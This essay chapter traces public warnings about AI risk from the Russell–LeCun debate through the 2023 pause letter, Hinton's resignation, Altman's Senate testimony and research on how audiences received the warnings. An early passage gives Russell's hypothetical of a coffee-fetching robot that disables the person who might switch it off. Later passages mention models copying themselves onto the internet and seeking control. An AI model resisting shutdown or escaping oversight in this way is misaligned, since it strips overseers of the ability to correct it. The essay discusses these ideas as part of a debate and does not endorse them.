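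Muehlhauser (2016), who had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), answered within days in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. He agreed that any danger was probably decades away and said that Bostrom and others had always thought so. He also denied that anyone he knew feared malevolent AI. He quoted Russell's explanation that a machine maximising a function of only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be terrible even though the machine did exactly what they specified. For example, a power station's controller designed only to minimise the cost of electricity might harm fish by overheating the river used for cooling.

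The two sides came closer to their real disagreement when LeCun (2019) argued in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that AI had no survival instinct because it had never needed to evolve. Russell replied on Facebook that a machine would have a reason to protect itself without such an instinct, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Suppose a robot scores 1 point for delivering coffee and nothing otherwise, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a person will switch it off on the way. If the robot can press a button that disables the person first, its expected score rises from 0.99 to 1, so a robot that maximises its expected score will press it.

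LeCun answered that no sensible engineer would give a robot only that goal. In the example, a penalty of more than 0.01 points for pressing the button would prevent the harm. They therefore disagreed about whether designers can anticipate every such button, or notice a missing penalty in time to add it. Ordinary engineering experience supports LeCun's view as long as people can test a machine safely and correct it. Russell's worry applies to machines capable enough to make correction difficult, which nobody had built.

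One episode gave some reason to doubt the sceptics' sense of timing. According to Metz, LeCun said that a machine able to beat the European champion at Go was unlikely to exist, two weeks before DeepMind revealed in January 2016 that its program AlphaGo had done so. The mistake does not discredit his views on extinction, but it shows that a leading insider could misjudge what a rival laboratory had already done. Hassabis, whose laboratory built AlphaGo, called the views of both Musk and Zuckerberg extreme, but wanted researchers to prepare while things were calm.

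### Google employees and the Pentagon contract

Other insiders warned about harm from existing AI. In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse video from drones. More than 4,000 of them signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war.

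The signers won most of what they asked for within about two months. Google said it would not renew the $9 million contract when it expired in 2019. Days later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons, though it still accepted other military work. About a dozen employees resigned in protest, but most signers kept their jobs. Dismissing 4,000 people would have damaged the company far more than losing a small contract, while a single engineer would have been easy to dismiss.

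The victory was limited in the same way as Wiener's refusal in 1947, because the Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors. In February 2025 Google also removed the promise about weapons from its principles, which no law required it to keep.

### Timnit Gebru's departure

Timnit Gebru had much less protection. She co-led Google's AI ethics team and was already well known for research showing that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In 2020 she and several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word.

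"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that training ever larger language models used a great deal of energy, and that the people most exposed to climate change would benefit least from them. Text collected from the internet over-represents some groups and contains a lot of abuse, and developers were collecting too much of it to check. The paper also warned that readers would see understanding in fluent sentences that the system had only assembled from patterns. It recommended that researchers choose and document their data carefully before making models bigger.

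Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She asked who had reviewed it and set conditions for staying. In December 2020 Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. She said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased. Even if he was right, gaps like these are normally a reason to ask for revisions rather than withdrawal.

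More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Pichai apologised for the distrust the episode had caused and promised a review. Two months later Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led the team with Gebru and co-written the paper, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files. The paper appeared in March 2021, and the dispute brought it many more readers. In December 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from several foundations.

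Gebru gained attention, published replies, an organisation and some money, but Google went on building larger language models. She had questioned a technology that the company already used in its search engine, whereas the Maven petitioners had asked it to give up one small contract. She also lost her job, the most visible penalty any insider suffered for speaking out in these years, while Musk, Altman and the 2015 signatories kept theirs.

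## The warnings of 2023: who gave them and what they asked for

Google's managers tried to stop Gebru and her colleagues from publishing their paper on language models in 2020. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited that paper first in its pause letter. By then language models were consumer products. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Over the next eleven weeks, thousands of people asked for a pause, Hinton left Google, Altman asked the US Senate to license companies like his own, and the heads of three leading laboratories signed a statement about human extinction.

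### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures when the letter became public a week later. The total passed 27,000 that spring and had reached 31,810 by August 2026. Bengio, Russell and Musk were among the first to sign. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter's date.

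The signatories wanted the six-month pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key companies. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, official tracking of large computing facilities, a way to mark AI-generated material, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

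Two days after Fortune's report, the institute stressed how little it wanted to stop. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that other research could continue and that people could keep using existing systems. But it now described the limit as models "larger than GPT-4", which is not quite the same as more powerful, because a smaller model can outperform a larger one if its developers train it better. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's size secret, so a rival could not be certain whether its next model was larger. In practice, only a few companies could afford to train anything close to GPT-4, and they would have known roughly how their models compared. Still, Berg's two types of experiment had been much easier to recognise than a model over this limit.

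OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit how fast the computing power used to train them grew. The signatories replied that this point was "now".

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign. Neither did LeCun, though someone added his name before the institute had proper checks. He wrote on Twitter that he had not signed and disagreed with the premise. In April he and Ng argued in an online discussion that a pause would hold back useful research, and that governments should regulate products instead. Gebru and her co-authors also rejected the letter, although it cited their work, because they thought it dwelt on imaginary future minds and neglected the harm companies were already doing.

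### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton had not signed the letter either, although he was worried about AI that spring. Metz (2023), in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, reported on 1 May that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit. For the same reason, he had not signed a second letter, which 19 current and former leaders of an academic AI society had published a few days after the first.

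According to Metz, part of Hinton now regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that someone else would have done it if he had not. When people asked how he could work on something dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that you go ahead with a thing when it is "technically sweet", but he had stopped doing so.

The same day, Hinton wrote on Twitter that Metz had wrongly implied he left Google in order to criticise it (reproduced in Hypebeast, 2023). He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which had "acted very responsibly". This made his warning more convincing, since nobody could put it down to a quarrel with his employer, but less useful to anyone who wanted to know whether a particular company was behaving badly.

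Resigning from Google must have been easier for Hinton than saying publicly that his life's work might end badly. He was 75 and said that his age was part of the reason he left. CNN reported that he had worked at Google part-time for a decade, and Google had paid $44 million for the company he founded with two students, so leaving was not a great financial sacrifice.

Hinton's excuse is weak, at least for the early years. When he took up neural networks in 1972, few researchers believed in them, so few others were about to do the same work. By 2012 there were more. In TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, a 2025 interview, he said that without him things "might have been delayed a week or two", and that he did not feel very guilty. That estimate is hard to believe, given that he spent four decades on an unfashionable idea.

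### Why Hinton changed his mind

Hinton had expected machines to overtake people in 30 to 50 years or longer, according to The Millennial Source's *Why did Geoffrey Hinton, aka the “Godfather of AI,” leave Google?* (2023). He had thought neural networks were a poor imitation of the brain and would improve as they became more like it. In 2022, as Google and OpenAI trained much larger models, he began to suspect that the networks were in some ways better than the brain. He has often mentioned a Google model that could explain why a joke was funny.

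One of his reasons was how much the models knew. A neural network stores what it learns in the strengths of its connections, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and Hinton put the largest models of the time at a trillion at most. Yet he told a conference on 3 May that they knew about a thousand times as much as a person, as reported by Sara Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. If so, the standard training method, which Hinton had helped to develop, might pack knowledge into connections better than the brain does. (The brain still does better on another measure, because people learn to speak from far fewer words than a model needs.)

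His other reason was that copies of a digital model can share what they learn. If a company gives 1,000 copies different documents to read, each copy can also gain what the others learned.

1. Each copy works out how its connections should change to predict its own documents better.
2. The computers average the 1,000 sets of changes.
3. Every copy applies the average.

The copies are still identical afterwards, and each has learned from all the documents while reading only a thousandth of them. This works because digital computers follow the same instructions exactly the same way, so a given connection does the same job in every copy. Brains are all wired differently, so even a perfect record of the connections in Hinton's head would be useless to a student. He has to explain quantum mechanics to her in words, and she has to change her own connections until she understands it.

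If a model has a trillion connections and recording a change to each one takes 16 bits, one copy can send 16 trillion bits to another. Linguists estimate that speech carries about 39 bits a second, so a person would have to talk for roughly 13,000 years to convey as much. That overstates the difference, because much of what the copies exchange is redundant and engineers can often compress it several hundredfold. Even after that compression, a person would need decades to say it all.

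Hinton knew that developers had been training models on many machines at once for years, but the models had never been this good. In a BBC interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said that GPT-4 far exceeded any person in general knowledge and could already do simple reasoning. He did not think it was more intelligent than people yet, but thought such systems soon might be.

None of this shows that an intelligent machine would hurt anyone. On that point, Hinton relied on much the same argument as Bostrom and Russell, that machines able to set their own subgoals would soon seek more control. He added that a machine could do damage without a body, since it could learn from books how to manipulate people into acting for it. Hinton has as much authority as anyone on how neural networks learn, but less on how a machine that seeks control would behave, since nobody has seen one. LeCun had worked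 on neural networks for almost as long and rejected Hinton's conclusion.

Hinton said he wished he had a simple solution to push, but he had none. He thought it might be rational to stop developing AI but naive to expect that to happen, because companies and countries compete. His one hope was that cooperation should be possible, since everyone would lose if machines took over. Everyone would also lose in a nuclear war, and Franck's committee had hoped for cooperation on similar grounds in 1945.

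### Bengio's new dates

Bengio talked more about the pace of AI progress than about brains. In April he wrote on his blog that he would probably not have signed the pause letter a year earlier. He changed his mind because machines could now converse well enough to pass for people, much sooner than he had expected.

He was more specific when he testified to the Senate in July. He said he and many other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. He was especially worried that it might arrive in about five years, because neither researchers nor governments would be ready. He still thought the models were poor at deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, but he had worked on that problem for years and no longer assumed it would take decades to solve.

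A forecast of a few years to a few decades is too wide to be proved wrong soon, and a forecaster who has just been badly surprised may overcorrect. In Bengio's favour, he was revising his own published views in a way that made his career look worse. At the end of May he told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work and would have put safety before usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop.

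### Altman's proposal to the Senate

On 16 May Altman testified about rules for AI before a Senate subcommittee (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). When Senator John Kennedy asked for plain, specific reforms, Altman proposed three. A new agency should license any AI project above a certain level of capability, and should be able to take the licence away. It should set safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether the model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts should then audit the results.

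Another senator, Jon Ossoff, asked where the line should be. Altman said the easiest measure was the computing power that went into a model, but he would prefer to define dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating people's beliefs. He wanted the scheme to exempt small companies and open-source developers. GeekWire (2023) noted that he thought oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI.

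Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for much more powerful systems, which might take a long time to arrive, and not for what models could do at the time. His proposal would therefore have required no sacrifice from OpenAI at first. He did not offer to pause, but he said the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. For a short time, then, OpenAI was doing something close to what the pause letter asked, though it had not agreed to it.

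The other witnesses disagreed about the agency. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher who had founded two AI companies, supported it and wanted a safety review like the one for new medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM did not support it and instead wanted existing regulators to apply rules for particular uses of AI. Her position makes it harder to argue that every AI company wanted a licensing agency for its own advantage, although IBM sold different products and had different interests.

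Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered at length about jobs. Marcus then said that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. When Blumenthal pressed him, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong". He did not mention extinction, though two weeks later he signed a statement that named it as a risk of AI.

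### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed by then, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. They included Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. The center had confirmed each signature by email or in person. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta, Facebook's parent company, had not signed. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet.

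Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, kept the statement short on purpose. He told The New York Times that he wanted to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, and that a list of 30 possible measures would have diluted the message. His choice makes sense because almost any remedy would have lost the support of at least one of three signatories, Bengio, Hinton and Altman. Bengio wanted a pause, Hinton thought a halt was unrealistic, and Altman wanted licences for future systems and meant to carry on building.

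A short text also makes it safer to speak. In a preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisation said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. A researcher who privately fears extinction may keep quiet because she expects her colleagues to laugh at her, and some of them may be keeping quiet for the same reason. A public list of names shows them that others share their fear. HOLO described the statement as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private.

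The hundreds of people who signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI did not promise or request anything specific. People could sign whether they put the risk at one in a thousand or one in two. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war did little to clarify what they wanted, since governments fight pandemics mainly with medicine and research, and try to limit nuclear weapons with treaties and inspections. In 2015, by contrast, thousands of researchers had called for safety research in a letter that did not mention extinction.

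Hendrycks told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The statement on extinction risk served that purpose well, though the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked the same day whether it was a marketing ploy. Hendrycks also said that people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before anyone built the atomic bomb. When Franck's committee had that conversation, it did name a remedy, international control, but the government ignored it.

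### The case for building while warning

Hinton had given up a position and Bengio had publicly revised his view of his own work. The three executives warned of extinction but continued to develop new models. Their reasons for continuing deserve an answer, whatever their motives were.

Senator Christopher Coons asked Altman how OpenAI decided that a model was safe enough to release. Altman said that building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it all at once would not go well. He said it was better to release models while they were still weak and flawed, so that people and governments had time to understand them and work out what rules they needed. The hearing was some evidence for this. Senator Josh Hawley remarked that it could not have happened a year earlier, because the public had not yet noticed the technology.

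The executives' reason for building powerful AI, as opposed to showing it to people, was that careful developers should be at the front. Altman had told Musk privately in 2015 that someone other than Google should build it first, and Anthropic gave a similar explanation in March 2023. If powerful AI is coming anyway, a cautious company with the best models can study the dangers where they first appear and show competitors and governments what good practice looks like. It can do much less of this if it falls behind.

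Critics reply that this reasoning speeds up the race it is supposed to make safer. Marcus told the senators that OpenAI had begun with a promise to be free of financial pressure and was now largely beholden to Microsoft. Competition with Microsoft, he said, had pushed Google's parent company to rush out products and pay less attention to safety. The pause letter called the race "out-of-control". Releasing weak models early may give society time to adapt, but a successful release also attracts investors and rivals, which shortens that time.

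Whether a careful company reduces the risk of disaster by joining the race depends on how much it makes everyone hurry. In an invented example, a careless company leading alone has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A careful company has a 10 per cent chance and, if it joins, is as likely as the careless one to come first. If its entry changes nothing else, the overall risk falls to 15 per cent. But if competition makes both companies cut corners and raises each one's risk by half, to 30 and 15 per cent, the overall risk rises to 22.5 per cent, and the careful company should have stayed out. If haste raises each company's risk by a third, the overall risk stays at 20 per cent.

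Nobody knows the real figures, and founders are poor judges of them because they tend to see their own company as the careful one. OpenAI's founders thought they would be more careful than Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI thinking they would be more careful than OpenAI.

Executives can consistently ask for a rule that slows everyone while refusing to slow down alone, because a company that stops by itself may just lose its place to a rival, whereas a law would hold back both. But this defence depends mostly on their request for a law, so they have to keep making it. In May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate again. Fortune (2025) contrasted his earlier call for a licensing agency with his new message that America needed sensible regulation that "does not slow us down".

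### How the speakers of 2023 differed from Joy

| | Joy in 2000 | Hinton and Bengio in 2023 | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the exact field | None in genetics, nanotechnology or robotics | Helped to invent deep learning | Ran leading AI laboratories |
| Number of speakers | One | Two, with many other researchers | Three, with other executives |
| Working product | None of the machines he feared | Chatbots based on their research | Chatbots and other systems from their own companies |
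| Request | Give up dangerous lines of research for good | A six-month pause (Bengio); no specific remedy (Hinton) | Licences for future systems (Altman); no halt |

Joy had relied on Kurzweil, Moravec and Hasslacher to tell him what was technically possible, so critics could dismiss him as a non-expert in a way they could not dismiss Hinton or Bengio. The Christian Science Monitor observed at the time that AI insiders' concerns were attracting particular attention. But the insiders' expertise, like Franck's, mostly did not extend to policy. Altman told the senators that military uses and privacy law were very far outside his area, and Marcus said much the same about international politics. Both men were asking for new institutions, and a senator may know more about those than either of them.

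The number of people who warned is less impressive than it looks, because they were not independent of one another. Hinton and Bengio had been colleagues for decades and had been surprised by the same few models. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who also signed the extinction statement, was Hinton's former student. Of the three men who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Hinton and Bengio warned and LeCun disagreed. That is far more agreement than one would expect if the fear were eccentric, but it is well short of a consensus. Even so, critics could no longer dismiss the warning as one man's oddity, as some had tried to do with Joy.

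The existence of a product may have mattered more than either. Blumenthal opened the May hearing with a recording that sounded like his own voice, but software trained on his speeches had produced the voice and ChatGPT had written the words. Joy could not have demonstrated a self-replicating machine to Congress. People who doubted Hinton could try a chatbot themselves, though its ability to write a convincing speech is only indirect evidence about whether a machine might seize power. Altman urged the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature".

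The people who gave warnings in 2023 also asked for far less than Joy had, although they described an equally large danger. Their most demanding request would have paused one kind of training at a handful of companies for six months. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could have begun that pause at their own laboratories without a law, but none of them signed the letter requesting it.

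## How the 2023 warnings were received: suspicion of motive and measured effect on opinion

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei said that AI might end humanity but kept building it, so many people looked for another motive behind their warnings. Some critics thought the warnings made the products sound powerful, or prepared the way for rules that would keep competitors out. Others complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm that AI companies were already doing. The suspicions about motive fit some of the speakers much better than others. But even a completely sincere speaker could distract people from existing harm, and researchers have since tried to measure whether the warnings had that effect.

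### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts and turns them into fears. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the word to AI, remarking that people make such claims "when they're selling something". A company that says its chatbots may lead to a machine capable of overpowering humanity is also claiming to have built something extraordinary. Vice admitted that its own technology writers often liked this kind of story.

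Criti-hype can be unintentional, because a journalist or professor who exaggerates what a model can do helps to sell it whatever his motive. The charge could therefore fit Hinton, who told an audience that the models knew roughly a thousand times as much as a person. But it is weak as a claim about his motive, because he had left Google and had no product to promote. Altman and Amodei, by contrast, had to keep persuading investors to pay for very expensive computers.

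New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* suggested that Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a failed cryptocurrency exchange, kept their names in the press by predicting an AI apocalypse. It conceded that both men might believe what they said.

The best reply to the charge is the simpler explanation in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and that the rush to build more such systems then made people worry. The dates support this order for the first wave of spending. Microsoft announced a new investment of several billion dollars in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the pause letter. The dates are weaker evidence about later investors, who had already heard the warnings when they invested.

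Defenders can also point out that frightening the public is a risky way to sell anything, since it invites regulation and lawsuits. That argument holds for ordinary dangers but is weaker for extinction, from which an investor would lose no more than everyone else. An investor may therefore infer from a warning how profitable the technology could be, without being much deterred by the risk.

### Rules that keep competitors out

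Altman's request for a licensing agency invited suspicion of regulatory capture, in which an industry influences the rules or the regulator for its own benefit. In October 2023 LeCun publicly accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting this, and Ng said some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models.

A licensing requirement can protect a large company from competition even if the regulator is honest. If compliance hypothetically cost $20 million a year, a company with $2 billion in revenue would spend 1 per cent of its revenue on it, and a company with $40 million would spend half. Altman had asked for an exemption for small companies and open-source developers, which answers part of the objection. But a rival large enough to threaten OpenAI would probably no longer qualify.

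Still, a rule can help both an established company and the public. Few start-ups can afford to run drug trials on their own, but hardly anyone wants to abolish the trials. Whether an AI licence would be worth having depends on whether its tests would catch dangerous models, not on Altman's motives. LeCun's motives were also open to question, since his employer, Meta, gave away its models and strict licensing could have made that harder.

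The pause letter drew a different suspicion, that it favored OpenAI's competitors. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post of March 2023, argued that the limit of "more powerful than GPT-4" matched OpenAI's product so closely that the pause would mainly stop OpenAI. Other companies, including some that employed signatories, could use the six months to catch up. Some Europeans had suspected the 1974 moratorium of the opposite effect, helping the laboratories that were already ahead.

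This charge fits Musk, who had just incorporated xAI. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* added that his foundation had given the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other donor the institute listed. The charge does not fit Bengio or Russell, who had no competing model to finish. It fits Hinton even less, because he was not asking for a licence or a pause.

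Gebru and her colleagues, however, did not regard professors as independent. In a statement on the pause letter, DAIR (2023), the research institute she founded, described academics enjoying the AI boom as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley" and argued that they should not make the decisions. Technology companies do pay for a lot of university research and hire many students. But a professor who depends on an industry has more reason to reassure the public than to alarm it, so this dependence doesn't explain his warning well. It might better explain why he asks for a short pause rather than a permanent halt.

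### Attention taken from present harms

Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, the four people named on the "stochastic parrots" paper, responded with a statement listing present harms that they thought the pause letter had ignored: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic text and images were spreading, and a few people were gaining more power. They also thought the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" shifted responsibility from companies to machines, when it "properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

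They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold them accountable for what their models produce. They also agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as marking AI-generated material. Many of the two groups' demands were compatible, although each group disliked the other's reasons.

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, noted that existential risk had by then come up in the White House and 10 Downing Street, so the attention that the editors objected to was real. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

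Some executives made the same complaint. Nick Clegg of Meta warned that speculation could crowd out more immediate problems, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called it absurd to spend all the public's time on extinction. Rules written with extinction in mind might have restricted both companies, which built large models. Anyone who distrusts Altman's warning because of his business has the same reason to be careful with Clegg's and Gomez's reassurance.

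To prove that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms, a critic has to show more than that the two subjects compete for newspaper space. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* examines whether each supposed effect occurred, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it then took attention from present harms. The total attention people give to AI is not necessarily fixed. A reader frightened of superintelligence may spend less time on football and more on everything to do with AI, including biased software.

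The warnings probably did not quickly deprive the critics of funding. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million in August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, and in November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on the public. But it is impossible to tell from these grants how much the critics would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

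If talk of extinction does distract, it distracts most when it comes from people the public believes. A respected professor such as Hinton would then do more damage than an executive suspected of advertising. The speakers most open to the distraction charge therefore tend to be those least open to charges about motive.

### Testing for distraction

The best test of the charge that such warnings distract the public from AI's immediate harms comes from two political scientists in Zurich. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

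The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines with opening paragraphs about existential risk from AI, another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of The New York Times. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated each outcome's likelihood and impact.

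The table gives the average difference between people who read about existential risk and people who read nothing. The adjusted P-value corrects for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested (they registered 69 in advance). By convention, a value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
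| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about existential risk made people somewhat more worried about it. They did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms, and in February they slightly increased it. In June, people in every group considered AI more capable of immediate harm than of existential harm, and thought immediate harm more likely.

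One result could support the distraction claim. In the May experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the June experiment was larger and found a small rise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that rise, calculated from its unadjusted P-value of 0.45, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall as large as May's lies well outside it.

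Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good evidence against the simple charge that people who hear about extinction stop caring about biased software. But critics such as Gebru mostly feared that legislators, funders and editors, who have limited time, would choose the wrong subject. Participants can rate both dangers highly, so their scores don't show which one a committee would choose if it had only one afternoon for a hearing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review published more than a year later, makes the same distinction and treats the effect on institutional agendas and funding as an open question.

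The experiments also measured opinions once, soon after a few short texts. They cannot show what months of headlines do.

### Joy and Russell before an audience of experts

Most research on warnings tests people who know little about the technology. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested AI specialists and used Joy's 2000 essay as one of his texts. He emailed about 1,090 people, mainly researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Few were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported his work.

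Field randomly gave each participant one of four readings:

- a passage by Russell explaining why a capable machine might pursue the wrong goal
- Joy's *Wired* essay
- part of *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected a dramatic acceleration of AI within a few years
- a *Wired* news article about preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither human-level machines nor extinction

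Before and after reading the text, participants said how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". They also said whether they found the text plausible and convincing.

The readers rated Russell's passage highest. None of the texts changed their beliefs by a statistically significant amount, though they drifted slightly towards more concern. Some readers were plainly irritated. One complained of the same thinking that Kurzweil used in his books, where he extended a trend in computing power until it matched human intelligence. Brown and Duguid had objected to similar reasoning in 2000.

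Only 87 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text if they were evenly spread. Answers to the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on a five-point scale. If Field had compared only the final answers of two groups of 22, he would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about one point. He also had each person's earlier answers. If their correlation with the later ones was 0.8, for example, he would have had the same chance of detecting a difference of a little over 0.6 points.

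Both figures are far above the shift of 0.28 points that Hoes and Gilardi found with their headlines. Field would have needed nearly 300 readers for each text to detect a difference that small reliably from final answers alone. His survey can rule out that a few pages by Russell convert sceptical experts in large numbers, but it can't distinguish a modest effect from none. The ratings are also harder to trust because 24 people dropped out, and those who found a text foolish may have been more likely to stop.

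The texts differed in argument, age and style as well as in author, and any of these differences might explain Russell's lead in the ratings. Joy's essay was more than 20 years old and mostly about technologies other than AI. The lead therefore does not show that experts prefer an AI pioneer to an eminent outsider.

Field's first set of questions is more informative than his experiment. Of all participants, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43 per cent thought people generally overstate those risks. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the specialists' name for Bostrom and Russell's argument about machines that resist being switched off. People familiar with the term were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

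Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be true, but worried people also have more reason to read about the dangers, and people who dismiss the subject are less likely to learn its vocabulary. A correlation between familiarity and concern cannot separate the two explanations.

### Jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the messages about AI most likely to make Americans sign a petition or call a politician, rather than just persuade them that a danger exists. They worked for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They believe that AI could cause extinction and want the public to demand regulation, so they were testing ways to win support for their own position.

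On 20 and 21 October 2025, the researchers tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, in a survey of 1,063 people. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. The researchers used these choices to compare how compelling the themes were.

Of the six themes, jobs ranked first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

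The method ranks themes against each other, so one had to finish last even if all 18 messages would have moved people to act, and one had to finish first even if none would have. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower its average a lot, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health. Respondents were choosing sentences on a screen, and nobody checked whether they later contacted anyone. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom thought of them as a political matter, and many felt it was up to them to retrain.

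The sponsors' interests give reasons both to trust the result and to doubt it. People who fear extinction must have been disappointed to learn that the fear persuades so few others, which makes the result more believable. But Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in a June 2025 survey, so the test also confirmed a strategy it had begun to recommend.

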